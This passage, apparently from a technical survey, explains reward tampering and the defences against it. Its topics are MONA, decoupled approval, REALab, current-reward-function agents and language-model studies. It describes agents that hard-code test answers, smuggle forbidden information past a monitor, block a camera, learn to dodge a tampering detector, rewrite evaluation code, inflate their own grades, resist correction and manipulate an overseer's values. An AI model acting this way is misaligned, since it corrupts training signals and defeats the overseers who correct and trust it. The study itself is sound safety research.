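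MONA also left the agent able to take a shortcut within the second step. In some cases it wrote code that recognised each test and returned the expected answer without solving the problem. The length penalty removed the incentive to do this here, since such code tends to be long.

**Deciding on loans.** In the second task, the same model wrote a summary of a loan application and then accepted or rejected the application using only the summary. It was supposed to ignore the applicant's nationality, and a monitor penalised summaries that referred to it. The researchers constructed the data so that nationality predicted the correct answer every time, while cash flow predicted it 70% of the time. A correct decision earned 1 and a wrong one −1, so the best average score without using nationality was 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4.

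Over five random seeds, the ordinary agent came close to a perfect score, although the monitor found almost nothing to penalise. Changing only the nationality in each application sharply lowered that score, so the agent's decisions depended on nationality, and its summaries must have been passing on information that the monitor missed. The MONA agent scored about 0.4, and changing the nationality made little difference.

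The researchers also checked whether this was really a multi-step strategy by giving the ordinary agent's summaries to an untrained copy of the model and letting the copy make the decisions. Early in training, the copy did almost as well as the agent. Later the gap widened, which suggests that the agent had learned to coordinate its two steps. In one experiment, the researchers accidentally reversed the monitor's score, so that it rewarded references to nationality, and the results stayed much the same. They think the model already tended not to mention nationality before training. The experiment is therefore good evidence that later rewards can teach an agent to pass on forbidden information, but weaker evidence that pressure from a monitor makes it do so covertly.

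**Blocking a camera.** The third task, Camera Dropbox, is a game with two boxes on a four-by-four grid. The agent gets 1 point for each box it pushes into a hole, loses 0.01 for each move, and has at most 50 moves. A camera watches the hole and ends the game when it sees a box go in. The designers want the agent to push in one box, but it can earn more by blocking the camera with one box and then pushing both into the hole.

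In this game, the researchers varied the horizon from 1 step to all 50. They worked out the best way to play the intended game, then based the approval for each action on how well an ideal player could do afterwards. With a horizon of 1, the agent didn't learn to block the camera, but blocking became more common as the horizon grew. When they added random errors to the approval, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task well, though even with large errors they could find a horizon that gave good performance without hacking. Longer horizons remained safe when blocking the camera took more boxes, and so more moves, but in practice a designer won't know how many steps the shortest hack takes.

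The researchers found the same contrast when they trained neural networks, averaging over ten runs of each method. When they started MONA training with an agent that already blocked the camera every time, the agent unlearned the habit, so MONA's success in this game can't be due only to the agent never coming across the hack. But the approval came from an ideal player of the intended game, so it was far better informed than the scores in the two language-model tasks, and it gave the agent the intended behavior to learn in place of the hack.

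### What happens with a less reliable approver?

Heath (2026), in *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox*, examined the data the MONA researchers had released, then replaced the ideal approval with a learned one. Heath trained two simple classifiers on examples of play, one to predict whether an action would lead to the intended behaviour and the other to predict whether it would lead to hacking. The learned approval was the predicted probability of the intended behaviour minus the predicted probability of hacking.

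| Training | Hacking | Intended behaviour |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning (released data) | 91.5% | 7.7% |
| MONA with ideal approval (released data) | 0.0% | 99.9% |
| MONA with Heath's best learned approver | 0% | 11.9% |

The first two rows confirm what the original data contain, but they don't independently replicate the experiment. The third row comes from a new run in which the agent never hacked but also seldom did what it was supposed to do. That agent had trained for only 1,536 steps, compared with about a million in the original experiment. Most of Heath's results come from a single random seed.

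Heath warns that the absence of hacking may only reflect this short training, since an agent that fails at everything has no opportunity to hack. The classifiers may also have been too weak to teach the agent much. We can't tell from Heath's run whether longer training would have taught the agent the intended behaviour or led it to actions that the classifiers wrongly approved of.

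## Can an action still corrupt the approval it receives?

One-step training removes the incentives that depend on later scores, but an action can still affect its own score if the training system reads that score after the action has taken place. Rohin Shah, a DeepMind researcher who later worked on MONA, describes a case in the Alignment Newsletter. A personal assistant keeps its user's satisfaction ratings in a file and learns from them. If it rewrites the file to show perfect satisfaction, the training system reads a perfect score for that action. Setting the discount factor γ to 0 doesn't remove this incentive, because the rewrite raises the action's own score rather than a later one.

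### True approval and recorded approval

Uesato and colleagues analyse this with a corrupt-feedback decision problem, a model that separates the overseer's real opinion from the score that reaches the training system. The overseer's true approval of an action k in state s is δ(s, k). A corruption function c then turns it into the recorded score:

recorded score = c(s′, k, δ(s, k))

Here k is the query, the action that the overseer scores, and s′ is the state that follows the agent's action. The timing problem arises because the corruption depends on s′, which lets the agent influence the corruption by choosing what to do.

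Everitt, Krakovna and colleagues (2017) present an earlier version of the model in *Reinforcement Learning with a Corrupted Reward Channel*. In one of their examples, a house robot discovers that standing in the shower short-circuits its reward sensor and gives it the maximum reward. Its records show a higher score for showering than for baking cakes, but the robot cannot tell from them which score, if either, is false. They prove that no learning method can reliably cope with such errors unless it can assume something about them. Every combination of true rewards and corruption has a counterpart in which the good and bad states are swapped but the records are the same, so a policy that does well in one does badly in the other. Any policy's worst-case shortfall from the best possible result is therefore at least half that of the worst policy.

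Uesato and colleagues assume that corruption adds an amount that depends on the new state but not on the query:

recorded score = δ(s, k) + c(s′)

A button that adds points to whatever score comes next would fit this assumption. The researchers think the assumption is too strong for many real settings, but even this simple kind of corruption is enough to distort ordinary training.

In ordinary one-step training, the query is always the action a that the agent has just carried out. The agent therefore learns to choose the action with the highest

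δ(s, a) + E[c(s′) | s, a],

which is true approval plus expected corruption. Suppose honest work deserves a 5, while tampering deserves a 0 but adds 10 to the recorded score. The records show 5 for honest work and 10 for tampering, so training favours tampering, although the overseer never approved of it.

If tampering works only 40% of the time, the expected corruption is 4 and honest work still earns more approval on average. Tampering earns more once it works more than half the time, so training can start to favour tampering simply because the agent has become better at it.

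### Scoring an action before it happens

One remedy is to score an action before the agent takes it. Uesato and colleagues describe an agent that sends the overseer a written proposal and acts only after receiving a score. In the example, the overseer gives 5 to a proposal to do honest work and 0 to a proposal to tamper. The agent might still tamper, but the training system has already received the 0, which makes tampering less likely in future. The overseer could also block any proposal with a low score.

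Shah points out that when the assistant proposes to rewrite the satisfaction file, the overseer only has to notice that this wouldn't help the user. The overseer doesn't have to recognise that it would falsify the training signal. But an overseer who mistook the rewrite for useful maintenance would still approve it.

An action can still corrupt its approval if it happens after the overseer gives the score but before the training system reads it. If the overseer scores a proposal in the morning and the score stays in an editable file until the evening, the agent has all day to change it.

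The main drawback is that learning is slow, because the agent has to wait for a person before every action and may need millions of actions to learn a task. The overseer also has to score each action before seeing its immediate result.

### Decoupled approval

Decoupled approval offers similar protection without making the agent wait. At each step:

1. The agent samples an action from its policy.
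2. It samples a query from the same policy, independently of the action.
3. It carries out the action.
4. The overseer scores the query, judging how good it would have been to do that in the original state.
5. The training system reads the recorded score and makes the query more or less likely in future.

The action that the agent carries out gets no score of its own. If it tampers with the records, it changes the score of whatever the query happens to be. With the numbers above, there are four possible recorded scores:

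| Action carried out | Recorded score if the query is honest work | Recorded score if the query is tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 5 | 0 |
| Tampering | 15 | 10 |

Ordinary one-step training produces only the 5 in the top left and the 10 in the bottom right, so tampering looks better. Decoupled approval produces all four values. Honest work scores 5 points higher than tampering in both rows, and because the query is independent of the action, queries about tampering are no more likely than queries about honest work to fall in the bottom row.

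Everitt and colleagues (2017) also consider letting an agent learn about something other than what it is currently doing. They observe that a robot in ordinary reinforcement learning finds out how good the shower is only by standing in it, which is where its sensor fails. If it could also learn about the shower from other places, it could take a majority vote. When at most q places give false reports, reports from more than 2q places are enough, so three reports can outvote one false report. Uesato and colleagues' version is less thorough because the query always concerns the agent's current state. But drawing queries from the agent's own policy has a practical advantage, because the overseer spends time on actions the agent is likely to take.

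In 2017, Stuart Armstrong and Xavier O'Rourke proposed a similar separation for systems that answer questions. The system trains only on answers that the human supervisor never sees.

### Why the corruption cancels

The simplest form of decoupled approval uses policy gradients, a family of methods that adjust a policy directly. Let θ stand for the policy's adjustable numbers, π(k | s) for the probability it gives to k in state s, and α for the size of each adjustment. After each step, the update is

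θ ← θ + α × (recorded score of k) × ∇ log π(k | s).

The last factor is the direction in which to change θ to make k more likely. A high score moves the policy far in that direction, and a negative score moves it the opposite way. If the query were always the action carried out, this would be the ordinary policy-gradient rule.

Leaving out α, the average update under the additive assumption is

E[(δ(s, k) + c(s′)) × ∇ log π(k | s)].

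The new state s′ depends on the action and not on the query, and the agent samples the two independently. The average therefore splits into two parts:

E[δ(s, k) × ∇ log π(k | s)] + E[c(s′)] × E[∇ log π(k | s)].

The final factor is zero. To see why, write it as a sum over all possible queries:

Σ π(k | s) × ∇ log π(k | s) = Σ ∇π(k | s) = ∇ Σ π(k | s) = ∇1 = 0.

The policy's query probabilities always add up to 1, so it can't make every query more likely at once. A bonus that goes equally to all queries therefore cancels out, leaving the same average update that the agent would have received from uncorrupted approval.

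To put numbers on this, suppose the agent currently tampers 20% of the time and that θ is a single number that makes tampering more likely as it rises (a logistic curve). The factor ∇ log π is then 0.8 for a tampering query and −0.2 for an honest one. Ordinary one-step training gives an average update of

0.2 × 10 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 5 × (−0.2) = +0.8,

so tampering becomes more common. With decoupling, the expected corruption is 0.2 × 10 = 2 for either query. The average recorded score is 2 for tampering and 7 for honest work, and the average update is

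0.2 × 2 × 0.8 + 0.8 × 7 × (−0.2) = −0.8.

Tampering becomes less common, and the update is the same as it would be with true scores of 0 and 5.

The cancellation holds only on average. In 4% of steps, the agent tampers and also draws tampering as the query, so the recorded 10 reinforces tampering. Other steps make up for this, but large corruptions make learning noisier, so the agent may need many more steps. The proof also covers only the direction of each update, so it doesn't guarantee that a neural network trained this way will end up with the best policy.

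Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval and ordinary one-step approval on 1,000 small, randomly generated problems, each with ten states and four actions, in which the corruptions were larger than the true rewards. They counted a run as a success if the agent earned more than 80% of the true reward that its approver could earn. Decoupled approval succeeded in all 1,000 problems, and ordinary one-step approval succeeded in 35%.

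### The correction for Q-learning

Q-learning instead keeps an estimate of each action's score, usually takes the action with the highest estimate, and moves an estimate towards each new score it receives. Just adding a separate query can fail here because the agent's preferences change during training. While tampering has the higher estimate, the agent mostly tampers and mostly asks about tampering, so the scores for those queries tend to include the bonus. The bonus is usually absent when honest work has the higher estimate, and the agent then mostly asks about honest work. Over training as a whole, tampering queries therefore coincide with corruption, even though a query can't cause it.

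The correction makes an update larger when its query was less likely. At any point in training, this adds the same expected amount of corruption to each estimate, so the differences between the estimates converge to the true differences in approval. In a test problem with two actions, Uesato and colleagues ran each method 100 times from random starting estimates. The corrected method favoured the right action more than 80% of the time in 98 runs. The same method without the correction did so in 15 runs, and ordinary one-step approval did so in none.

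This kind of incentive is easy to miss in a causal influence diagram of one step, because no arrow leads from the query to the corruption. The two are linked through the policy, which affects both the queries and the actions as it changes.

### When only tampering queries gain

The proof depends on the corruption being the same for every query. Suppose instead that tampering adds 10 only to the scores of queries about tampering. For example, an assistant might alter the records so that every entry about editing the records shows a high score.

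| Action carried out | Recorded score if the query is honest work | Recorded score if the query is tampering |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Honest work | 5 | 0 |
| Tampering | 5 | 10 |

Let p be the probability that the agent tampers. An honest query now always scores 5, while a tampering query scores 10p on average. Each update therefore makes tampering more common on average if the agent already tampers more than half the time, since 10p is then more than 5, and rarer if it tampers less than half the time.

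Uesato and colleagues call actions like this "self-aggrandizing", because they raise the recorded score specifically for queries about themselves. The 2017 paper uses the same word for a state, such as the shower, where the agent observes a falsely high reward for that state and has no other source of information to check it against.

Decoupling still helps in this example. Ordinary one-step training gives tampering a 10 every time the agent tries it, so even a rare attempt gets reinforced. Decoupled approval gives full credit only when the query and the action are both tampering, which is unlikely while tampering is rare. Uesato and colleagues suggest that their guarantees might hold in a weaker form if self-aggrandizing actions are rare enough at every step, but they leave the proof to future work.

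How rare tampering must be depends on the size of the bonus. The turning point is the true gap divided by the bonus, which here is 5/10, or 50%. A bonus of 100 would lower it to 5%, and with a bonus of 5 or less, tampering would never be favoured. Designers can't calculate the turning point in advance if they don't know how large a bonus an undiscovered form of tampering could bring. Decoupled approval could also entrench tampering in an agent that already tampers most of the time.

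Rewriting the satisfaction file replaces every score instead of adding to it. If the file shows 10 for every query after the agent tampers, honest and tampering queries both score 10 in those steps, and the usual 5 and 0 in the others. The average gap is then 5 × (1 − p), where p is the fraction of steps with tampered scores. Honest queries still score higher on average, but the gap shrinks as tampering becomes more common, and if the agent always tampers, the scores contain no information.

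With a human overseer, self-aggrandizing corruption seems more likely than a uniform bonus. An assistant that persuades its manager that editing the records is good practice raises the manager's opinion of that action, but not of every other action. The wording of a query can also sway the overseer who reads it, and independent sampling doesn't prevent that. Farquhar and colleagues say decoupled approval has a similar aim to MONA but depends on stronger assumptions.

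### The REALab experiment

In 2020, Uesato and colleagues tested decoupled approval in REALab, a simulated 3D world in which an agent can physically interfere with its own training signal. *REALab* (2020), the paper that introduced it, explains that most simulated environments assume the feedback is secure, which may be unrealistic once a system can affect the people or machinery that produce it. In REALab, the distance between two blocks on the floor represents the score. Pushing or throwing one block changes the next score, and moving the other changes all later scores.

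In the main task, the agent moved around a large room collecting apples. Small apples were worth 1 point and a large apple was worth 10. The large apple was behind a door that opened when the agent stood on a sensor. Collecting the large apple ended the episode, so the best strategy was to collect the small apples first.

The researchers trained an agent on secure rewards, then used its estimates of long-run reward, rather than a person's judgement, to approve the other agents' actions. This approver neither rewarded nor penalised tampering. The researchers counted an episode as tampering if the true and recorded scores ever differed by more than 10.

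| Agent | Episodes with tampering | Average true return |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary reinforcement learning | 78% | 1.0 |
| One-step approval, Q-learning | 26% | 9.5 |
| One-step approval, policy gradient | 18% | 13.4 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning without the correction | 19% | 10.2 |
| Decoupled approval, Q-learning | 12% | 11.9 |
| Decoupled approval, policy gradient | 6% | 13.7 |
| Trained on secure rewards | 6% | 14.8 |

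The agent trained on secure rewards had nothing to gain from moving the blocks, so its 6% rate was presumably accidental. Decoupled approval with policy gradients had the same rate. With Q-learning the rate was twice as high, possibly because the correction works less well in a neural network than in a table of separate estimates.

The largest drop in tampering, from 78% to 26% or 18%, came before decoupling was added. The drop isn't purely an effect of the shorter horizon, because the ordinary agent learned from rewards for apples while the one-step agents learned from an expert's scores for every action. But the one-step agents behaved much as the theory predicts. They mostly collected apples and tampered when their route happened to pass the blocks, but they didn't go out of their way to create an opportunity. Decoupling removed most of the opportunistic tampering that remained.

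These figures are averages over only two training runs per agent, though the researchers measured each trained agent over 5,000 episodes. Tampering rates differed by less than 3 percentage points between runs, except for ordinary reinforcement learning, where they varied by 20 points across three runs. True returns differed by less than 1 between runs, so the difference between 13.4 and 13.7 means little.

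The researchers also tried penalising tampering directly. They trained a neural network to detect it, and the detector caught every case of tampering by an ordinary agent that hadn't trained against it. They then trained a new agent with a penalty for suspected tampering and ended the episode whenever the detector put the probability of tampering above 50%. This agent tampered in 84% of episodes. It learned to alternate between the two blocks, moving each a little at a time, and in 46% of episodes it tampered without triggering the detector. The penalty had trained it to avoid detection, because undetected tampering was still rewarded. Decoupled approval doesn't depend on detecting tampering, so there is no detector for the agent to evade.

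In a second task, the agent had to collect some objects and avoid others, and the researchers used an approver trained to avoid tampering. All the approval-trained agents tampered in 1% to 3% of episodes, with or without decoupling, compared with 68% for ordinary reinforcement learning. Decoupling therefore seems to matter most when the overseer doesn't penalize tampering.

### Limits of the experiment

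REALab resets the blocks after each episode, but Shah notes that real-world tampering may be permanent. The agent would then keep receiving false scores and might never learn the right policy. Decoupled approval also works by not reinforcing tampering after the agent has tried it. That is enough if each attempt does little harm, but not if a single attempt is unacceptable, as when a system rewrites the code that computes its reward. Shah adds that this may matter less for a future system that reasons about its actions in advance, since removing the incentive could keep it from tampering at all.

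The actions in REALab were also small movements, and the agent needed several of them to reach a block and move it. Uesato and colleagues expect real systems to receive approval for much larger actions, such as an instruction that sets off a long series of movements. In one such action, an agent could both find a way to tamper and do it. One-step training wouldn't discourage this because it would all happen within a single step, so decoupling becomes more important as steps get longer.

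Longer steps also make decoupled approval harder to give. The overseer has to score an action the agent didn't take, without seeing its results. A trained network can estimate that score well for a small movement in a simulated room. But if the step is a week of work on a software project, a person would have to judge the whole plan without seeing it carried out.

### Tests on language models

In a language-model version of decoupled approval, an assistant would write two replies independently and send one, and the overseer would score the other. No published experiment appears to have trained a language model this way. The MONA experiments used no separate query, but Farquhar and colleagues tried a loosely related method in which a frozen model finishes the task.

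Other experiments tested whether language models corrupt their scores at all. *Assessing the Empirical Evidence for Loss of Control from Agentic General-Purpose AI* (2026) reviews 2024 work by Denison and colleagues, who trained models on a series of tasks that were increasingly easy to game. Some of the models then rewrote their own reward function in a new setting without being trained to. They did this in less than 1% of cases, and further training reduced the behavior but did not eliminate it. The review treats this as evidence that models can learn to tamper, but notes that such an artificial series of tasks may not arise in normal training.

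*Does Self-Evaluation Enable Wireheading in Language Models?* (Africa and Ting, 2025) comes closest to testing the separation of a model's influence from its reward. Africa and Ting trained two fairly small models, Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B, on arithmetic, on judging whether film reviews were positive, and on summarising news articles. In one condition, the model graded its own answer from 0 to 1 and received that grade as its reward. In another, it still graded itself, but the reward came from an outside measure of quality.

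The models inflated the grades when the grades counted in training. On summaries, the average grade was about 0.92 higher than the measured quality when the grades counted and about 0.55 higher when they didn't. On the film reviews, the excess was about 0.20 when the grades counted and close to zero or negative when they didn't. The outside measure for summaries was word overlap with a reference text, which is often low even for a good summary, so some of the 0.55 may not be real overconfidence. The difference between the two conditions is more informative, since the models used the same instructions in both.

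Each answer received a single reward, so this inflation didn't depend on later scores. Africa and Ting also prove that shortening the horizon can't remove the incentive to manipulate. Suppose an agent can always get a recorded reward of 1 by manipulating the measurement, while honest work yields at most r. With discount factor γ, manipulating at every step is worth 1/(1 − γ), and working honestly once before manipulating is worth at most r + γ/(1 − γ). The difference is at least 1 − r for every γ. If honest work yields 0.2, for example, manipulating is worth at least 0.8 more, whether γ is 0 or 0.99.

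They fixed this by taking the reward out of the model's control, which is simpler than decoupled approval. Sampling a separate query wouldn't have helped, because whichever answer the training system scored would have come with its own inflated grade.

*RewardHackingAgents* (Atinafu and Cohen, 2026) studied a more practical version of the problem. Agents built on TinyLlama and Qwen, two openly available language models, were asked to improve machine-learning programs in a folder that also contained the code for measuring the results. The instructions said nothing about changing that code, but the agents changed it in about half of the episodes. None of these changes affected the score when the researchers calculated it with an untouched copy of the code kept outside the folder. This protection increased the typical running time by 25% to 31%.

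The agents weren't learning from the scores, so the result is better evidence of how often a model will alter an evaluator within its reach than of training incentives. The benchmark also counts any change to the evaluation code as attempted tampering, which could include clumsy edits. Still, an outside copy is an effective defence when a program computes the score, and it doesn't depend on the corruption being uniform. It is harder to apply when the score is a person's opinion, because there is no untouched copy of the person to consult.

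## Does scoring with the current reward function protect the judge?

Current-reward-function optimisation relies on keeping a copy of the standard that a person applies. Designers can sometimes do this, although they can't keep an untouched copy of the person. The agent predicts the outcome of each possible plan, then scores it with the current reward function, even if that function would later change. A plan to rewrite the function gains nothing from the rewrite itself, because the agent doesn't use the rewritten function to score the plan.

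In their paper on reward tampering, Everitt and colleagues trace the idea to the computer scientist Jürgen Schmidhuber, who was designing agents that could change any part of their own code, including the part that computed their reward.

### The change in the objective

Let Sₜ be the state of the world at time t, Θₜ the reward function in force at that time, and R(Sₜ; Θₜ) the resulting reward. At time k, an ordinary agent chooses actions to maximise the expected value of

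Σ R(Sₜ; Θₜ),

where the sum runs over all later times t. A current-reward-function agent maximises the expected value of

Σ R(Sₜ; Θₖ).

Only the subscript on Θ has changed. The current reward function Θₖ is already fixed when the agent acts, so the agent can't influence it. The sum still includes all later rewards, so unlike a one-step agent, this one can accept a loss now for a gain several steps later.

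The rocks-and-diamonds grid from earlier shows the effect. The weights start at +1 for each rock and −1 for each diamond, the reverse of what the user wants, until the agent visits the user or flips them itself. With one diamond and two rocks available, three possible plans earn the following at each time step once the objects are in place:

| Plan | Reward by the weights then in force | Reward by the initial weights |
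| --- | --- | --- |
| Flip the diamond weight and collect everything | 3 | 1 |
| Leave the weights alone and collect the rocks | 2 | 2 |
| Visit the user and collect the diamond | 1 | −1 |

An ordinary agent takes the first plan. That plan is worth only 1 under the initial weights, so a current-reward-function agent has no reason to make the flip. But the initial weights are wrong, and it isn't yet clear whether the agent will let the user correct them.

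### Agents that plan for a change of goals

A current-reward-function agent replans at every step using the reward function in force at that step, so its goals change if the function does. For example, it might spend several steps pushing rocks into the goal area and then push them out again to make room for diamonds.

Some agents take this into account when they plan. Such an agent predicts that if it visits the user, it will go on to collect the diamond, which the initial weights score at −1. It therefore walks around the user and collects the rocks. Its incentive to preserve the present function follows this path:

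action → later reward function → later action → later state → reward by the present function

The AI researcher Stephen Omohundro argued in 2008 that agents would generally try to protect their goals for this reason. Such an agent doesn't tamper with its reward function, but it resists correction.

Other agents ignore the coming change and plan as if the present reward function will govern all their later choices. Visiting the user doesn't change a plan's value, so they neither seek nor avoid a visit. In this grid, the user's square is on the direct route to the rocks, so the agent steps on it, the user corrects the weights, and the agent collects the diamond as intended. This result depends partly on the layout, because if the user stood in a far corner, the agent would go straight to the rocks and stay uncorrected. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *'Indifference' methods for managing agent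 rewards*, describe related techniques, including one that makes an agent act as though it doesn't anticipate a change of reward function.

Everitt and colleagues think the choice between the two kinds of agent depends on whether it matters more to protect the reward function from accidents or to let the user change it. They also suggest that Q-learning may naturally produce an agent that ignores changes to the reward function, while some versions of SARSA, a method that learns from the actions the agent actually takes, may naturally produce one that plans for them.

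### Three assumptions

These results depend on assumptions about the reward function, and each can fail.

- **It is private.** The function affects the world only through the agent's own actions. If other people or programs can inspect it, the agent may gain by changing it, for example to convince them that it will cooperate.
- **It is uninformative.** The function carries no information about how the world will develop. Otherwise, an agent that plans for changes might alter the function because the user's reaction would reveal something useful.
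- **It is state-based.** Today's function scores future states of the world, without regard to the reward function in force at that time. A function that gave points for "high scores in December" would break this rule, since it would favour making December's scores easy to earn.

An agent that ignores changes needs only the first and third assumptions, because it plans as if it will never observe later reward functions. The third is easy to break by accident. A reasonable-sounding goal such as "keep the manager satisfied" breaks it, because what satisfies the manager in December depends on what the manager values then.

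### A version for deep learning

In many learning systems, values change gradually with experience, and the system doesn't simulate futures and score them with an explicit function. *Modification-Considering Value Learning for Reward Hacking Mitigation in RL* (Opryshko, Jain and Gilitschenski, 2026) therefore treats each new experience as a possible change to the agent's goals. The agent first learns to estimate rewards from examples that contain no hacking. When a new experience brings a surprising reward, the method trains two temporary copies of the agent, one with that experience and one without it. It then scores both copies' behaviour using the agent's current estimates and discards the experience if the copy trained with it scores lower.

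They tested this on a version of rocks and diamonds in which a switch makes each rock pay +10 instead of −1. The ordinary learner exploited the switch, while the modified one performed about as well as an agent trained on the true reward, averaged over ten random seeds. Freezing the early reward estimates also worked in five of seven tasks, but it failed badly where those estimates contained errors.

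The protection comes from the clean examples at the start. Without them, the method did no better than ordinary learning in a box-moving task. If the early estimates already assign high value to the wrong thing, the method will preserve the mistake, so it can't replace a good initial judgement.

### Learning goals without choosing them

Agents that score with the current reward function and accept correction don't plan for that correction. Another approach lets the agent anticipate, but not control, what it will learn about its goals. Armstrong, Leike and colleagues (2020), in *Pitfalls of learning a reward function online*, call such a learning process "uninfluenceable" and explain it with an envelope. An agent told to maximise the reward that someone wrote in the envelope an hour ago can't change its goal, but if the goal is whatever the envelope contains an hour from now, the agent can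 write its own. The agent also can't change the goal if it is defined as what someone would have written had they never turned the agent on. It could still put a note in the envelope, but it would learn nothing from the note about what that person would have written.

Another experiment used a small grid where a child asks a parent which career to pursue. Becoming a banker earns 10, becoming a doctor earns 1, and every move subtracts 0.1. In one case, the agent can predict that both parents would answer "doctor". An agent that adopts a goal only after asking gives each career half the weight until then, so it avoids both parents and becomes a banker, which it values at 0.5 × 10 − 0.1 = 4.9. By the correct standard, it has earned −0.1. In another case, the mother would say "banker" and the father "doctor", and the agent walks to the mother and back to get an answer it could already predict.

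Direct learning is one way to avoid this. The agent treats the user's intended reward function as a hidden fact about the world, and the user's statements and corrections as evidence about it. In the rocks-and-diamonds grid, a direct learner that trusts the user goes to the user as soon as possible and then pursues the right goal. It gains nothing from false evidence, because that wouldn't change what the user intended.

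Deciding what counts as evidence about the intended function is difficult. The agent never observes that function, so the designer has to specify in advance how the user's behaviour relates to it. If the designer gets this wrong, the agent may dismiss a genuine correction as uninformative or draw the wrong conclusion from data it has corrupted.

With a **counterfactual reward function**, the agent maximises the reward function that would have been in force if it had followed some fixed, harmless policy. In the grid, that policy might be to walk to the user and stay there. An agent that has learned how the user makes corrections can predict that the resulting function would reward diamonds, so it collects the diamond. Armstrong and colleagues gave their career-seeking agent a similar rule, under which the right career is the one the mother would name if asked. When both parents favoured "doctor",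 the agent went straight to the doctor's stethoscope and earned 0.9. However, an agent with a counterfactual reward function may ignore a real correction if the user wouldn't have made it under the harmless policy.

Both designs leave an incentive to seek information. Suppose a direct learner thinks it equally likely that the user wants only diamonds or only rocks. With one diamond and two rocks available, anything it collects has an expected reward of zero. If it knew which the user wanted, it would earn 1 in the first case and 2 in the second. The answer is therefore worth up to 1.5 points per time step on average, so the agent gains by getting it quickly. Everitt and colleagues warn of an agent that "forcefully interrogates the user". A reward function that penalised interrogation would discourage this, but an agent that considers only rocks and diamonds has no reason to avoid it.

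### Answers that nobody reads

The same counterfactual idea can apply to an oracle, a system that only answers questions. A forecast can make itself come true, so rewarding an oracle for accuracy can reward it for manipulating its readers. Armstrong and O'Rourke (2017), in *Safe Uses of AI Oracles*, propose occasionally hiding an answer from everyone and letting an automatic system check it against later events. If I is 1 when the answer is hidden and 0 otherwise, the oracle's reward is

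I × (score for accuracy).

The oracle receives no reward for any answer that people read, so the answer that maximizes its reward is the one that would be correct if nobody read it.

An experiment tested this with forecasts of the profits of 26 fictional companies. Publishing a forecast changed a company's profit to 70% of what it would otherwise have been, plus 60% of the forecast. A company that would have earned 6 would earn 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 6 = 7.8 after a published forecast of 6. An oracle rewarded for the accuracy of published forecasts could forecast 10.5 and be exactly right, since 0.7 × 6 + 0.6 × 10.5 = 10.5. The counterfactual oracle learned to forecast 6, the profit if nobody read the forecast, so its forecasts were wrong whenever people read them.

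The automatic check must itself be secure, and later events must reveal the answer to the question. They reveal a company's profit, for example, but usually not the quality of an argument. *Counterfactual Planning in AGI Systems* (2021) describes a variant in which the hiding happens only in the imagined world the oracle uses for planning.

### When today's function sees a false picture

The formula for current-reward-function optimisation assumes that the function can score the true state of the world. In practice, it scores an observation, such as a camera image or a report. In the second rocks-and-diamonds grid, the agent could cover its view with fake diamonds. The current reward function would give that view the highest score, so preserving the function does not prevent this kind of tampering.

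Bill Hibbard, another AI researcher, proposed in 2012 to base rewards on the agent's beliefs instead. An agent that tapes pictures over its lens may still know where the real diamonds are, so a reward function that scores that knowledge would give it nothing for the pictures.

For this to work, the agent's beliefs must keep track of the real diamonds. In the grid, adding a fifth fake removes all the fakes and clears the view, so a model trained to predict future views will do better if it retains information about what lies behind the pictures. The reward function must also interpret the beliefs correctly. If one version of the model represents 90% confidence in the first of two possibilities as (0.9, 0.1) and a later version as (0.1, 0.9), the same reward function will encourage opposite behaviour. Everitt and colleagues show that an agent which ignores future changes to its model has no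 incentive to cause them, provided the reward function is fixed and the model is private.

They also consider rewarding the full history of actions and observations. In the grid, the designer could reward the agent only for moving one step up, moving one step right and stopping. This leaves no room for tampering, but a designer who knows the right sequence could simply program it.

Opryshko and colleagues ran into the input problem in Tomato Watering, a grid in which stepping into a bucket makes every square look like a watered tomato. Their method prevented the agent from exploiting the bucket only when they gave it a model that tracked the real tomatoes. Language models can also earn more observed reward than true reward. Çağatan and Zhao (2026), in *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents*, gave several models a text version of this grid without explaining the goal. OpenAI's GPT-5-mini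 averaged an observed reward of 13.26 but a true reward of 3.41, while the open-weight Qwen3-235B-Instruct scored 5.01 on both. The researchers hadn't trained the models on the task, so these scores are better evidence of existing tendencies than of what a training incentive would produce. Some of the gap may also be due to confusion about the grid.

### Fixing a person's judgement

Scoring with the current reward function corresponds, for a human overseer, to applying the values the person held before the AI influenced them. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions* with Bob, whom an AI can turn into a conspiracy theorist. Bob initially hates conspiracy content and scores the first exposure at −100. After it changes him, he scores each further exposure at +100. If Bob's values at the time determine each score,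 the total is −100 after one step, 0 after two and +100 after three, so the AI gains from influencing him over three or more steps. If his initial values determine every score, the AI never gains from influencing him.

Scoring with the current reward function protects only the values Bob starts with. If he is already a conspiracy theorist, it gives the AI an incentive to keep him one, even if he later starts to change his mind. Carroll and colleagues call this lock-in. They also describe Derek, who wants to be a poet but would be miserable as one. An AI that serves his initial ambition pushes him into poetry, and his values change as a result, even though the AI gains nothing from the change itself.

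False information is a separate problem. Suppose a manager judges a plan with benefits worth 8 points and costs worth 6, so its true value is 2. An assistant could describe the plan honestly, persuade the manager to stop caring about costs, or hide 5 of the 6 points of cost.

| Report | Manager's values after reading | Values before reading, beliefs after reading | Values before reading, true costs |
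| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Honest | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Persuades the manager to ignore costs | 8 | 2 | 2 |
| Hides most of the cost | 7 | 7 | 2 |

Fixing the manager's values removes the gain from changing them, but the misleading report still scores 7 because the old values are applied to false beliefs. Only the last column removes both gains, by evaluating outcomes as the person would if their beliefs were correct, an option Carroll and colleagues mention. Belief-based rewards would take the facts, such as the real cost, from the assistant's own knowledge. But someone would have to extract that knowledge reliably and put it in a form the manager's values can apply to.

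Even the middle column is hard to obtain from a real person. A program can apply Monday's reward function to a report written on Friday without being changed by the report, but a manager has to read the report, which may change the manager's values before they give a score. A colleague could summarise the report, but then the manager's judgement depends on the colleague, whose values may have changed from reading it.

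Designers can instead train a reward model on the manager's judgements before the assistant starts work, and then leave the model fixed. This protects the standard from later persuasion, but the model's scores still depend on reports that may be misleading, and any mistakes in the original judgements remain. Updating the model with new judgements would correct some of these mistakes, but would also add any influence the assistant has since had on the manager.

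People also break the assumption of privacy, because they act on their values. A manager who starts to care more about costs may cancel a project they would previously have continued. An assistant scored by the manager's earlier values could then gain by preventing the change in values, because the manager would be less likely to cancel the project. The assistant would have this incentive even if it ignored changes to its own reward function.

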